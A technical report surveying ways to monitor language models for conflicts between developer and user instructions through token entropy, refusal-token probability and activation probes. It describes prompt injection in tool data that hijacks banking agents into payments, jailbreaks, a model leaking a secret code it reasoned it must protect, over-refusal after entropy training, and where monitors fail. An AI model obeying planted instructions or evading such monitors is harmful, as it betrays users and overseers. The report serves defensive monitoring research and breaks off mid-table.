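# Detecting conflicts between developer and user instructions from a language model's entropy, logits, activations and output length

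## What an instruction conflict is and what a monitor can read

A large language model inside a product takes instructions from several parties. The developer, the company that builds the product, writes a system message that the model receives before the conversation starts and that the user often never sees. The user then types requests. If the model can search the web or open files, text from those tools also enters the input. The model processes all of this as one sequence of tokens (word fragments), with markers that show where each message begins and what kind it is. It has to learn from training how much weight to give each kind.

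The usual way to resolve a conflict is to rank the instructions. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) proposed that system messages should outrank user messages, and that user messages should outrank text from third parties such as web pages. Under this proposal, a model should still follow user requests that are compatible with the system message. A car dealer's sales bot should switch to Spanish on request, but it should not become a gardening helper because a user says it is one. When a lower-ranked instruction conflicts with a higher-ranked one, the model should ignore the lower-ranked one if it can, and refuse if it cannot otherwise proceed. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) uses four ranks (system, developer, user, tool) and gives the example of a maths tutor whose developer forbids giving away answers and whose user asks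 for just the answer. Most experiments put the developer's instruction in the system message, so "developer instruction" and "system instruction" mean the same thing below.

In this report, a conflict is a pair of instructions from sources of different rank that no single response can satisfy. For example, a developer might require every reply to be a JSON object (structured text that software can parse) because a billing program reads the replies. A user then asks for an explanation of the refund policy in plain prose, with no code or brackets. Both requests are reasonable and harmless. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) includes JSON against plain prose among its 41 test conflicts because a script can check which instruction the reply obeyed.

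*Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues, 2026) divides a task into goals (what to accomplish) and constraints (limits on how). Two constraints conflict when one instruction asks for JSON and another for prose. The maths tutor's rule is a constraint that blocks the user's goal. Two goals can also conflict, as when the system message asks the model to wrap the user's text in tags and the user asks it to swap the letter case of the system message.

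Some conflicts are hard even for a person to see, because the user's request doesn't mention the developer's rule. In one *IH-BENCHMARK* test (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026), the developer forbids the word "example", and the user asks what "e.g." means and requests a couple of examples.

### Three things a monitor might detect

A monitor is a program that watches a model run and raises an alarm. For instruction conflicts the alarm could mean any of three things, and they are easy to mix up:

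- **A conflict is present.** This is a property of the input. It holds or fails whatever the model goes on to do.
- **One side will win.** The outcome is the side the model follows: the developer, the user, or neither. It depends on the model as well as the prompt, and it can change from one run to the next.
- **The response is a violation.** There was a conflict, and the finished text breaks the developer's instruction.

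The refund example shows how the answers separate.

| What the user asks | What the model writes | Conflict | Outcome | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain refunds, no format given | Valid JSON | No | – | No |
| Explain refunds, no format given | JSON with a missing bracket | No | – | No, an ordinary mistake |
| Explain refunds in plain prose | Valid JSON | Yes | Developer | No |
| Explain refunds in plain prose | A paragraph of prose | Yes | User | Yes |
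| Explain refunds in plain prose | A paragraph, then a JSON object | Yes | Neither | Yes |

A perfect conflict detector would raise an alarm in the third row, even though the model did what the developer wanted. On a model that nearly always sides with the developer, almost every alarm would come from a case like this. The detector would raise no alarm in the second row, where the broken JSON crashes the billing program just as prose would, because no instruction competed with the developer's. OpenAI warns that in training, too, a model can fail a hierarchy test because the instruction was too complicated, not because it ranked the sources wrongly.

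Any outcome other than "developer" is a violation, but outcome and violation differ in timing and in what can go wrong between a decision and its execution. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2026) studied reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, and sorted failures by the first step that went wrong. In some failures, the working missed or misstated a relevant instruction. In others, it listed the instructions correctly but ranked them wrongly. In a third group, the working reached the right decision but the answer broke the rule anyway. For example, one system message contained a secret access code and an instruction not to reveal it. When asked for pseudocode describing its instructions, the model wrote in its working that the access code must not appear, then included it in the pseudocode. A monitor that read the decision from the working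 would have predicted compliance.

A model can also recognize a conflict and still fail to follow the instruction hierarchy. In a second experiment, Kariyappa and Suh told Gemma-4-31B-IT, an open-weight model from Google, to answer only in English, inserted harmless chat turns, and then asked for a reply in French. The model kept to English 61.7% of the time with one inserted turn and never with eight. When asked directly, however, the same model identified both the conflicting request and the non-compliant reply almost perfectly at every length. A conflict detector could therefore score close to 100% throughout this experiment while compliance fell to zero. The following sections treat the three targets separately because a good score on one is little evidence of a good score on the others.

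### Where the signals sit in the production of a token

A model writes one token at a time. For each token in the input it holds a list of numbers, typically several thousand long, and passes it through a stack of layers, each of which updates the list using information from earlier tokens. These lists are the activations. At the last position in the sequence, a final step turns the activations into one score for every token in the vocabulary. The scores are called logits, and the softmax function converts them into probabilities:

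$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $p_i$ is its probability. The software then draws a token from this distribution (sampling), appends it to the text, and repeats the procedure for the next token.

Suppose only three tokens are possible at the start of the refund answer: an opening brace with logit 3, "The" with logit 2, and "Sorry" with logit 0. Softmax gives them probabilities of 70.5%, 26.0% and 3.5%. Roughly one run in four would open with "The", which makes a paragraph of prose much more likely to follow. The same prompt on the same model can therefore produce a compliant or a violating answer, depending on which token is sampled. Many systems let the operator lower a "temperature" setting, which sharpens the distribution so the top token is sampled more often.

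The four signals come from different points in this process. Activations are available earliest, including at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. Researchers usually read them with a probe, a small classifier trained to recover some property from the numbers. Two further signals use the probabilities. Token entropy measures how spread out the whole distribution is, in nats, and is zero when one token has all the probability. Refusal-token mass is the total probability of the tokens that usually open a refusal, which in the example is the 3.5% on "Sorry". The fourth signal is the text itself, both its length and any hesitation wording, meaning visible phrases of doubt, objection or acknowledged conflict. A reasoning model can produce such phrases in its working before the answer begins, but the length is known only at the end.

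This order limits what a monitor can do with each signal. Before the model generates its first token, the monitor can look for a conflict or predict the outcome, but it has no response to check. If it waits for the full text, it can check for a violation, but by then the billing program may already have received the prose.

### How to score a detector

A detector usually gives each case a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a score triggers an alarm. Suppose a detector of violations has scored 100 replies, of which 20 are violations and 80 harmless, and the scores fall into three bands.

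| Score | Violations | Harmless replies |
|---|---|---|
| High | 15 | 4 |
| Medium | 4 | 16 |
| Low | 1 | 60 |

AUROC is the chance that the detector scores a random positive case (here a violation) above a random negative one (a harmless reply), with ties counting as half. The 20 violations and 80 harmless replies form 20 × 80 = 1,600 pairs. The 15 high-scoring violations each beat 76 harmless replies and tie with 4, which gives 15 × 78 = 1,170. The 4 violations in the middle band contribute 4 × 68 = 272, and the low one contributes 30. The total is 1,472 out of 1,600, an AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

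FPR95 is the share of harmless cases that a detector flags by mistake when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the real ones. To catch 19 of the 20 violations, the detector must flag the medium band as well as the high one. This also flags 20 of the 80 harmless replies, so FPR95 is 25%, a much weaker result than a reader might expect from the 0.92.

Precision is the share of alarms that are correct. At the same threshold it is 19 out of 39, or 49%. If the alarm covers only the high band, precision rises to 15 out of 19, or 79%, but the detector misses a quarter of the violations. Unlike the other two measures, precision depends on how common violations are in the traffic.

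### How often models keep to the hierarchy

Models did poorly in early tests of instruction conflicts. In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) gave six models of the GPT-4o generation pairs of simple, contradictory rules, such as writing at least 10 sentences and writing fewer than 5. Given a single rule, the models obeyed it between 74.8% and 90.8% of the time. When the system message contained one rule and the user message its opposite, they followed only the system rule in 9.6% to 45.8% of cases, averaged over several ways of wording and placing the prompts. In *IHEval*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) found a similar drop over nine tasks and 3,538 examples. GPT-4o scored 91.9 when all the instructions came in one user message and 70.0 when the sources conflicted. Llama-3.1-70B fell from 92.3 to 14.0. Both sets of figures are now out of date, but they show that the models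 didn't fail because they were unable to follow the rules.

McCauley and colleagues report the broadest recent results, covering 32 model configurations from GPT-4o, which was also in the early tests, to 2026 releases such as GPT 5.4. Average compliance was 84.6% when the user contradicted the system message and 69.6% when text from a tool contradicted the user, compared with 96.6% and 98.3% in control runs without a conflict. The differences between models matter more than the averages. In conflicts between system and user, GPT 5.4 followed the system message 98.3% of the time and Qwen 3 235B 60.4%. Closed-weight models averaged 88.7% on these conflicts and open-weight models 78.6%, so the models whose activations an outside developer can read also break the hierarchy more often on average.

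When the researchers strengthened a plain system rule with clauses such as an instruction to ignore attempts to override it, mean compliance on matched direct requests rose from 78.3% to 93.2%.

The newest frontier models do better still on their makers' tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 99.99% success against automated attacks in which a user tries to override system or developer instructions. At that success rate, only the rare failures that occur in heavy traffic would justify a monitor for direct conflicts. A monitor is easier to justify for smaller models and for open-weight ones, where failures are common. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, tested 14 open-weight models with 0.6 to 122 billion parameters, changing where each instruction appeared but not its text. In every Qwen model, a policy that came first in the system message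 lost most of its conflicts with later lines. Inside a single message, the first of two conflicting lines won 72% to 95% of the time. The outcome in these models therefore depends heavily on where an instruction appears, and a monitor that uses only the ranks of the two sources would often predict it wrongly.

The models also rarely mention the conflict in their replies. Laddha and colleagues searched for keyword patterns and found that at most 2.92% of the replies that took a side in a two-way conflict flagged or hedged it. Keyword matching will miss some unusual phrasings, but Geng and colleagues used a language model to find acknowledgements and also got low rates, from 0.1% to 20.3% depending on the model. Training may be part of the reason. For many conflicting instructions, Wallace and colleagues trained their model to give the answer it would have given without seeing the lower-ranked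 text, and such an answer would not normally mention a conflict. A developer who reads only the replies will seldom learn that two instructions conflicted, which is why signals from inside the model are of interest.

### Jailbreaks and planted instructions

Much of the evidence on such signals comes from attacks, mostly of two kinds. Both differ from the refund example in ways that affect what a detector learns.

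A jailbreak is a prompt that tries to get past a model's safety training and obtain harmful help, for instance with a phishing email. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) treats it as a user instruction that tries to override a system instruction to be safe. Wallace and colleagues note that jailbreaks often do not conflict with any earlier instruction, which fits the definition of a conflict better. A jailbreak conflicts with the developer's message if that message contains the safety rule, but if the rule exists only in the model's training, the input holds one instruction and there is no conflict to detect. A good answer to a jailbreak is also usually a refusal, while a good answer to the refund question is a valid JSON object that explains refunds. Signals tied to refusal may therefore work well on jailbreaks but miss a disagreement between a developer and a user about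 format.

Instructions planted in tool outputs, known as indirect prompt injections, involve a different pair of ranks. For example, a user asks for a summary of some emails, and one email contains a command to forward the inbox to a stranger, which the user would not want. A model could often follow both instructions, but McCauley and colleagues still count such cases as conflicts because the email has no authority to give commands. Kariyappa and Suh point out that whether tool text is an instruction can depend on the user's request. An email that asks for a product's release date is only content if the user wants a summary, but it is a request to act on if the user wants replies sent.

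Across the 32 configurations in IH-Benchmark, compliance with the system over the user correlated at 0.83 with compliance with the user over tools, but the reasoning version of Grok 4.20 scored 92.7% on the first and 61.2% on the second. A detector trained on jailbreaks may respond to harmful content rather than to conflict itself, and one trained on injections may respond to commands in places that should contain only data. Both could miss the conflict when a customer wants the refund policy in prose, because it involves neither.

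## Token entropy: what it measures and how well it separates conflicts

If two instructions call for different answers, one might expect the model's next-token probabilities to spread over both. Token entropy puts a number on that spread. A monitor can compute it without training data and without a list of words to look for. The formula, which Claude Shannon introduced in 1948, is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

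where $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$ and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. When $n$ tokens are equally likely and no others are possible, the entropy is $\ln n$, the maximum for $n$ tokens. The earlier example, with probabilities of 70.5%, 26.0% and 3.5%, has an entropy of 0.714 nats out of a possible 1.099.

### A two-way split in the refund example

Suppose the first token of the refund answer can only be a brace, which starts the JSON the developer asked for, or "The", which starts the prose the user asked for.

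| Probability of the brace | Probability of "The" | Entropy (nats) | Side the model usually follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.693 | Either |
| 90% | 10% | 0.325 | Developer |
| 99% | 1% | 0.056 | Developer |
| 1% | 99% | 0.056 | User |

The last two rows have the same entropy, although one model almost always complies and the other almost always breaks the developer's rule. Entropy depends on the probabilities but not on which tokens they belong to, so it measures only how undecided the model is. A detector that flags entropy above 0.3 nats would flag a 90/10 split in the developer's favour but miss a case where the model is 99% likely to break the rule.

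A model's compliance rate doesn't show how undecided the model is either. Balp-Straffon and colleagues report that Llama-3.1-8B genuinely complied with the system message in 13.2% of conflict trials before they intervened on its activations. The choice would have an entropy of 0.39 nats if the model had a 13.2% chance of complying on every prompt, but zero if it always complied on 13.2% of the prompts and never on the others.

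Real answers also vary in their wording, which adds entropy of its own. Let $w$ be the probability that the model follows the developer, and let $H_D$ and $H_U$ be the entropies among the tokens that open a developer-side and a user-side answer. If no token can open both kinds, the total is

$$H = h(w) + w\,H_D + (1-w)\,H_U, \qquad h(w) = -w\ln w - (1-w)\ln(1-w)$$

Only $h(w)$ comes from the conflict. A JSON object must open with a brace, so $H_D$ is zero. A paragraph about refunds could open with "The", "Our", "You" or "Refunds", and if these are equally likely, $H_U$ is $\ln 4$, or 1.386 nats. The first-token entropy is then 1.386 nats whether the model always follows the user's instruction over the developer's, is split evenly between them, or answers in prose because no developer has asked for JSON. In the even split, $h(w)$ contributes 0.693 and half of $H_U$ contributes the other 0.693.

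### Averages, peaks and chosen positions

Most published figures summarize entropy over many tokens. *Entropy Sentinel* (2026), a paper on monitoring language models through their entropy, defines three such summaries: the average, the maximum and the sum.

Suppose a 200-token refund answer begins with an even split between two tokens (0.693 nats), and the other 199 tokens average 0.1 nats. The average over the whole answer is 0.103, compared with 0.100 without the conflict, and that difference is much smaller than the ordinary variation between answers. The maximum preserves the spike, but a choice between "usually", "normally" and "typically" later in the answer can produce a higher one. In the sum, the spike adds about as much as six extra tokens of ordinary text. The later tokens reveal little about the conflict because, once the software has sampled the opening brace, the model is writing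 JSON and its probabilities are concentrated again.

A monitor can avoid some of this dilution by reading entropy at chosen positions. In *Uncertainty Signals for Network Intent Translation*, Alsamarneh and Alhussein (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to turn a network engineer's request into a switch command, then tested it on 198 requests with graded ambiguity. Some requests left out a value, such as the name of the port that serves an uplink, and others described the task loosely. The researchers took the highest token entropy in each word of the generated command, then averaged these separately over words that carry values and words that belong to the vendor's fixed syntax. The rank correlation was 0.43 to 0.85 between entropy on the value words and missing values, and 0.36 to 0.54 between entropy on the syntax words and loose descriptions.

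Entropy at the right position can therefore indicate what a request leaves open. It is less clear that entropy helps detect conflicts, because two conflicting instructions can each be clear. If one asks for JSON and the other for prose, a model that has learned to firmly prefer one source may not be uncertain at all.

The same study gives an example of confident error. Besides measuring token entropy, Alsamarneh and Alhussein generated up to 30 commands for each request and treated agreement among them as confidence. In three of their four settings, only 20% to 23% of the commands were correct, and with 30 samples the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.56 to 0.59. Because accuracy was so low, nearly all of that gap must be overconfidence. They point out that agreement between samples cannot detect errors the model makes consistently. A model that always follows the user's instruction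 over the developer's makes this kind of error.

Repeated sampling would still help researchers study conflicts. They could run the refund prompt 30 times and group the answers by which instruction each one obeyed, regardless of wording. This would estimate $h(w)$ on its own, but it would take 30 times as much computation as a normal answer.

### What happens when examples conflict

No published study appears to have measured token entropy on conflicts between developer and user instructions and scored it as a detector. *Combating Instruction Conflict via Energy-Driven Latent Conflict Detection* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a detector on these conflicts and compares it with five others, but none of them uses entropy. Two classify the prompt, two query a language model, and one tracks the model's attention. The "energy" in the title is the output of a small network trained on activations,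 not the entropy of the token distribution.

The available evidence therefore comes from related problems. All of it comes from open-weight models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, so it may not apply to the frontier models of late 2026.

*Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (Jiao, Wang and Hu, 2026) studies conflicts between examples of equal rank. In one task, the model is given equations in which a question mark stands for an unknown operation, and must infer the operation and apply it to a new pair of numbers. A typical prompt contains 8 ? 6 = 14, 3 ? 5 = 8, 9 ? 4 = 13 and 7 ? 2 = 5. The first three examples fit addition, and the last, corrupted one fits subtraction. Across two tasks and four models, a single corrupted example lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on average and by as much as 58. When corruption changed Qwen3-4B's answer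 from right to wrong on the arithmetic task, the model had used the minority operation 81% of the time.

Jiao and colleagues then measured the entropy of Qwen3-4B on this task, averaged over the tokens of its reasoning. It rose from 0.0952 nats with consistent examples (standard deviation 0.0239) to 0.1161 with one corrupted example (standard deviation 0.0217). The paper describes this 22% increase as significant, but entropy can be a poor detector of conflicts even when the averages differ significantly.

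The paper gives no AUROC, but the means and standard deviations imply one under two assumptions: that the standard deviations describe the spread across queries, and that both distributions are roughly normal. The difference between a random corrupted query and a random clean one then has a mean of 0.0209, and AUROC is the chance that this difference is positive:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\left(\frac{0.1161-0.0952}{\sqrt{0.0239^2+0.0217^2}}\right) = \Phi(0.65) \approx 0.74$$

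Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. On the same assumptions, a threshold low enough to catch 95% of the corrupted queries would also flag about 73% of the clean ones. Jiao and colleagues do not state what the standard deviations were computed over. If they were computed over averages of repeated runs, single queries would vary more and the AUROC would be lower.

Another experiment in the paper suggests how much averaging can hide the conflict. It uses the logit lens, which applies the model's final step to an earlier layer's activations to get a next-token distribution for that layer. The researchers prompted the model to name the operation directly. With consistent examples, a late layer gave the correct operation a probability of 0.532 and the rival 0.000. With one corrupted example, the probabilities were 0.393 and 0.221. Rescaled to sum to 1, these become 0.64 and 0.36,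 which give an entropy of 0.653 nats. The conflict can thus be large at the token where the model names the operation, even though it adds only 0.02 nats to the average over a chain of reasoning.

The researchers also tried to lower the entropy by switching off attention heads, the components that move information between positions. Switching off the five late heads that the corrupted example affected most lowered the average to 0.1120, about a fifth of the way back to the clean value. Switching off five heads from the other group they identified, which react strongly to corruption at particular positions, gave an average of 0.1148. They take this as evidence that these heads contribute to the uncertainty, but the changes are small compared with the standard deviations.

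These measurements concern whether a conflict is present. They don't show whether entropy predicts which side wins, because they include no comparison between the queries that Qwen3-4B got right despite the corruption and those it got wrong.

### Do hijacked agents hesitate?

An experiment on agents comes closer to the instruction hierarchy because its competing instructions have different ranks. *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think* (Zhu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in a simulated bank, where an agent reads account data and makes payments by calling tools. The 576 scenarios combine 16 user tasks, 9 attacker goals and 4 ways of planting the attacker's instruction. One way is to put it in external data, such as the note on a transaction. A run counts as hijacked if the agent calls the tool the attacker wanted.

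The attacks nearly always worked. Zhu and colleagues tried six defences, such as adding a warning to the prompt, but none lowered the overall hijack rate on either 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. They therefore looked for a signal inside the model, and reported that hijacked agents comply almost at once while showing abnormally high entropy. They call this "latent hesitation". The table gives their figures in order of entropy.

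| Model | Runs hijacked | Hijacked agents that acted in the next step | Mean entropy when hijacked (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 100% | 100% | 0.034 |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.2% | 95.2% | 0.118 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 97.2% | 99.7% | 0.136 |
| Qwen3-14B | 81.9% | 98.6% | 0.194 |
| GLM-4-9B | 100% | 88.8% | 0.195 |
| Qwen3-4B | 96.0% | 100% | 0.210 |
| Mistral-7B | 99.7% | 90.6% | 0.226 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 97.4% | 98.4% | 0.345 |
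| Llama-3-8B | 100% | 92.4% | 0.373 |

Hesitation is hard to see in these numbers alone. Gemma-3-12B obeyed the attacker in every run with an average entropy of 0.034, about the same as a choice between two options with probabilities of 99.4% and 0.6%. Llama-3-8B also obeyed in every run, with eleven times the entropy. The paper's other measure of confidence, the average log-probability of the generated tokens, ranks the models differently. Qwen3-14B is the most confident by that measure but only fourth by entropy. The agents' reasoning also rarely showed resistance, doing so in 4% to 9% of hijacked cases.

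The table gives entropies only for hijacked cases, so it cannot show whether they are abnormally high. Plots for three models include benign runs, and the hijacked runs do show higher entropy and more variation. However, the curves start out alike and separate over later turns. Between 89% and 100% of the hijacked agents had already called the attacker's tool in the step right after reading the injection. In most runs, then, much of the extra entropy appears after the payment, too late for a monitor to prevent it.

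The late rise in entropy could also occur without any hesitation at the moment of the decision. After a hijack, the conversation contains a payment unrelated to the user's task, and hijacked runs take more turns to finish. Either could make later text less predictable. The paper's appendix defines mean entropy as the average over the tokens of the hijacked step, and attributes high values to the conflict between the system prompt and the injected text. The appendix gives no AUROC for entropy, and the paper gives no threshold or false-alarm rate for it. The claim of latent hesitation is an interpretation of averages, and before relying on it I would want to compare hijacked and non-hijacked runs at the same step of the same task.

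The same paper does report AUROC for a probe, which Zhu and colleagues trained to tell hijacked runs from aligned ones. They read the activations at the tool input, where the injected text enters, and at the function call, where the agent commits to using a tool. They compared the two positions on three models.

| Model | AUROC at tool input | AUROC at function call | Hijacks caught at 5% false alarms, tool input | Hijacks caught at 5% false alarms, function call |
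|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.9997 | 0.9850 | 100% | 86.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.9931 | 0.8456 | 97.1% | 53.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.9920 | 0.8934 | 98.7% | 67.0% |

Across all nine models, the probe's AUROC at the tool input ranged from 0.878 to 1.000. This is far better than any result available for entropy, but the probe may be detecting the injected text rather than the hijack. In the three models with a 100% hijack rate, every agent that read an injection was hijacked, so the aligned runs must come from cases without an injection. A probe that only detected commands inside bank data could therefore score perfectly on those models.

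The difference between the two positions suggests the same thing. A probe for the agent's decision should do at least as well at the point where the agent commits to an action, but this probe does better at the point where the text has just arrived. In several models the best layer is also very early (layer 2 in Mistral-7B, layer 5 in Llama-3-8B), where activations still depend heavily on the wording of the input. None of this is conclusive, because the agent could settle on its action while it reads, and the best layer in Qwen2.5-32B was layer 53.

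The distinction between detecting injected text and detecting a hijack matters little in practice for models that obey nearly every injection. It would matter for a model that resists most injections, because a text detector would raise an alarm even when the model resisted. Qwen3-14B resisted the attack in about 104 of the 576 scenarios. Comparing those runs with the 472 in which it obeyed would show whether the probe, or entropy, can distinguish resisting from obeying when the injected text is present in both.

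### Refusals are more predictable than harmful answers

The largest entropy differences come from work on jailbreaks. In *Safety Instincts*, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran 1,000 jailbreak attempts against four models and compared the average per-token entropy of safe refusals with that of harmful answers.

| Model | Refusals (nats) | Harmful answers (nats) | Gap | Effect size (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
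| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.477 | 1.161 | 0.684 | 1.02 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.668 | 1.158 | 0.490 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.911 | 1.413 | 0.502 | 0.94 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.651 | 1.016 | 0.365 | 0.83 |

Cohen's d is the gap between the group means divided by the typical spread within a group. If both groups are normal with equal spread, the AUROC is $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$, which is between 0.66 and 0.76 here. Even the widest gap implies only moderate separation of individual answers. Entropy levels also differ between models, so a threshold of 0.9 nats would be well above the average entropy of refusals from Llama-3.1-8B but slightly below the average for Qwen2.5-3B.

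Shen and colleagues attribute the gap to training. Safety training repeatedly reinforces refusals, so the model's probability concentrates on a few refusal templates. A jailbreak pushes the model away from those templates into unfamiliar text, and they interpret the extra entropy as internal conflict. Their token-level analysis fits the first part of this account, since tokens that express refusal or risk had the lowest entropy and tokens that signal willingness to help, such as "Sure" and "Here", had the highest.

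A simpler explanation is that refusals have low entropy because they are formulaic. A phishing email can be worded in many ways, and so can a harmless birthday message. Showing that entropy reflects a conflict would require comparing harmful answers with harmless answers of the same kind and length. Comparing harmful answers with refusals cannot show this, because the two differ in type of text as well as in safety.

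In the refund example, an answer that violates the developer's instruction is a paragraph of prose, and a compliant answer is JSON. The violation would probably have higher entropy, because JSON's syntax makes many tokens predictable. If the developer required prose and the user asked for JSON, the violation would probably have lower entropy. A monitor trained on jailbreaks to flag high entropy would in that case flag the compliant answer and miss the violation.

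Shen and colleagues went on to use entropy for training. For each prompt the model writes four answers, and each answer's reward is its average entropy with the sign reversed:

$$r_i = -\bar{H}(o_i \mid q)$$

where $q$ is the prompt and $o_i$ is the answer. The method subtracts the group's mean reward, divides by the group's standard deviation, and makes answers with above-average scores more likely. Nobody labels any answer as safe. The training works because, on the harmful prompts they used, the model's most confident answers are mostly refusals.

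Training Llama-3.1-8B on about 15,000 unlabelled prompts with a reward for low entropy raised the share of jailbreak attempts it withstood from 84.3% to 99.1%. Rewarding high entropy instead lowered the share to 72.1%, and a random reward left it almost unchanged at 85.2%. These controls are good evidence that entropy and refusal are linked in these models. They don't show that entropy identifies unsafe answers in general, because the low-entropy reward would favour stock refusals whatever made them predictable. The models also began to refuse some benign questions as training continued, and Shen and colleagues warn that too much entropy minimization can lead to over-refusal.

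Training with this method lowers entropy directly, so a threshold chosen before training would no longer fit the model. Any remaining violations could also have lower entropy than before, which would make them harder for an entropy monitor to catch.

### Entropy while the model reads the prompt

A monitor can measure entropy before the model starts to answer. The model produces a distribution over the next token at every position in the prompt, and the entropy of that distribution measures how uncertain the model is about the next token of the user's text.

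*Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) describes one such detector. It computes a baseline from the entropies in a fixed system prompt, tracks the entropies through the user's message, and raises an alarm if they depart from the baseline for long enough. It is designed to detect adversarial suffixes, which are strings that an attacker's software optimizes and appends to a request. The method compares how predictable the system prompt and the user's message are, but it does not test whether they agree, and a polite request for plain prose contains no adversarial suffix to detect.

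In *What Intermediate Layers Know*, Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026) examined which features of prompt entropy separate harmful requests from benign ones. They used the logit lens to compute each prompt token's entropy at eight layers of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-7B, and compared static features, such as the mean, with trends along the prompt. One trend feature, Kendall's tau, is the number of token pairs in which the later token has higher entropy minus the number in which it has lower entropy, all divided by the number of pairs. For the sequence 2.0, 1.5, 1.6, 0.9, one pair rises and five fall, so tau is (1 − 5)/6, or about −0.67. Another trend feature, monotonicity, is the share of steps from one token to the next that move in the direction typical of harmful prompts. Two of the three steps in the same sequence go down, so its monotonicity is 2/3 if that direction is down.

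The following AUROCs are for distinguishing one collection of harmful requests from ordinary, benign chat requests, using a layer about two-thirds of the way through each model.

| Feature | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean entropy | 0.669 | 0.889 | 0.617 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.793 | 0.826 | 0.808 |
| Monotonicity | 0.971 | 0.939 | 0.741 |

Mean entropy varies widely across the three models, while Kendall's tau stays similar. Averaged over six pairings of benign and harmful sets, monotonicity reached 0.941 on both Llama and Qwen and 0.759 on Gemma. But the advantage of trends over mean entropy depends on the layer. At the last layer, mean entropy alone averaged 0.912 on Llama, 0.919 on Qwen and only 0.638 on Gemma.

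The direction of the trend also differs between models. Entropy falls over the course of a harmful prompt in Llama and Qwen but rises in Gemma. An operator who moved the detector from Llama to Gemma without checking the direction would flag the benign prompts instead of the harmful ones. Nikolenko and colleagues estimated the direction for each model from held-out data, so the method still needs labelled examples even though it trains no classifier. They caution that further fine-tuning could change the direction.

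The most informative test replaced the benign set with harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as a request for a fictional biography of an identity thief or a question about disposing of hazardous medical waste. Average AUROC for monotonicity fell from 0.941 to 0.348 on Llama, from 0.941 to 0.347 on Qwen, and from 0.759 to 0.436 on Gemma. Values below 0.5 mean that the detector usually scored the harmless prompts as more harmful than the harmful ones.

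Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that the signal reflects how a prompt is composed, not whether its meaning is harmful. They present the collapse as a diagnostic result, since most real traffic consists of routine requests. A signal based on composition is reasonable for a first filter, but the 0.941 is not evidence that the model recognizes harm. The Llama and Gemma models were base versions without chat training, so safety training cannot be the source of their signal. Because the labels describe only the prompts, the study cannot show whether entropy predicts that a model will comply with a harmful request.

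The corresponding test for instruction conflicts would keep the user's message fixed and vary the system message. The same request to explain a refund in plain prose would appear once under a system message that requires JSON and once under one that sets no format. Any difference in entropy over the user's words must then come from the system message. Further controls could check whether the contradiction or the mere mention of JSON caused the difference.

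## The probability of refusal words at the start of the answer

Entropy ignores which tokens hold the probability. Refusal-token mass depends on exactly that. The operator of a monitor chooses a set $R$ of tokens that usually open a refusal, such as "Sorry", "Cannot" and "Unable", and the monitor adds up their probabilities at the first position of the answer:

$$M_R(x) = \sum_{t \in R} p(t \mid x)$$

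Here $x$ is the whole prompt. Suppose a shop's AI assistant receives a question about opening hours, a request for a phishing email, and the same phishing request presented as a role-play. The probabilities below are made up.

| Opening token | Opening hours | Phishing email | Phishing email in a role-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sorry" | 0.05% | 70% | 3% |
| "Cannot" | 0.02% | 12% | 1.2% |
| "Unable" | 0.03% | 8% | 0.8% |
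| Refusal-token mass | 0.1% | 90% | 5% |
| All other tokens | 99.9% | 10% | 95% |

The model complies with the role-play request in about 19 of 20 runs, even though the probability of refusal words at the start of the answer is 50 times its usual level. A monitor with a threshold of 1% on that probability would flag the request before the model had written anything.

Ratios between these probabilities matter more than differences. The role-play request is about 5% of the way from the harmless level to the level of a near-certain refusal when measured in percentage points, but 58% of the way on a logarithmic scale. The choice of scale doesn't affect a threshold on the sum, but it greatly affects a classifier that combines evidence from many tokens.

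### One token or the whole vocabulary

Hu, Piet and colleagues (2024), in *Toxicity Detection for Free*, first tested a slower measure. They sampled 100 answers from Llama 2 to each of 200 prompts, half of them toxic, and counted the refusals. With false alarms limited to 1%, the count detected none of the toxic prompts. They attribute this to some harmless prompts being refused every time, so that no toxic prompt could score higher.

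First-token logits do not have this ceiling. At the same 1% false-alarm rate, a threshold on the logit of "I" caught 31% of the toxic prompts, compared with 13% for "Cannot" and 9% for "Sorry". These figures are rough because there were only 100 harmless prompts, so a 1% false-alarm rate means one false alarm.

The main test used ToxicChat, a collection of real user prompts with toxicity labels. Its test set has 4,721 harmless prompts and 362 toxic ones, including 91 jailbreaks. Besides the threshold on "Cannot", Hu and colleagues trained a classifier on the whole vocabulary. It converts each token's probability to log-odds, rescales the result, multiplies it by a learned weight and sums these values across all tokens. A penalty during training pushes most of the weights to zero. The table compares both methods with two separate moderation systems.

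| Detector | Toxic prompts caught at 1% false alarms | At 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold on "Cannot" | 34.0% | 8.3% |
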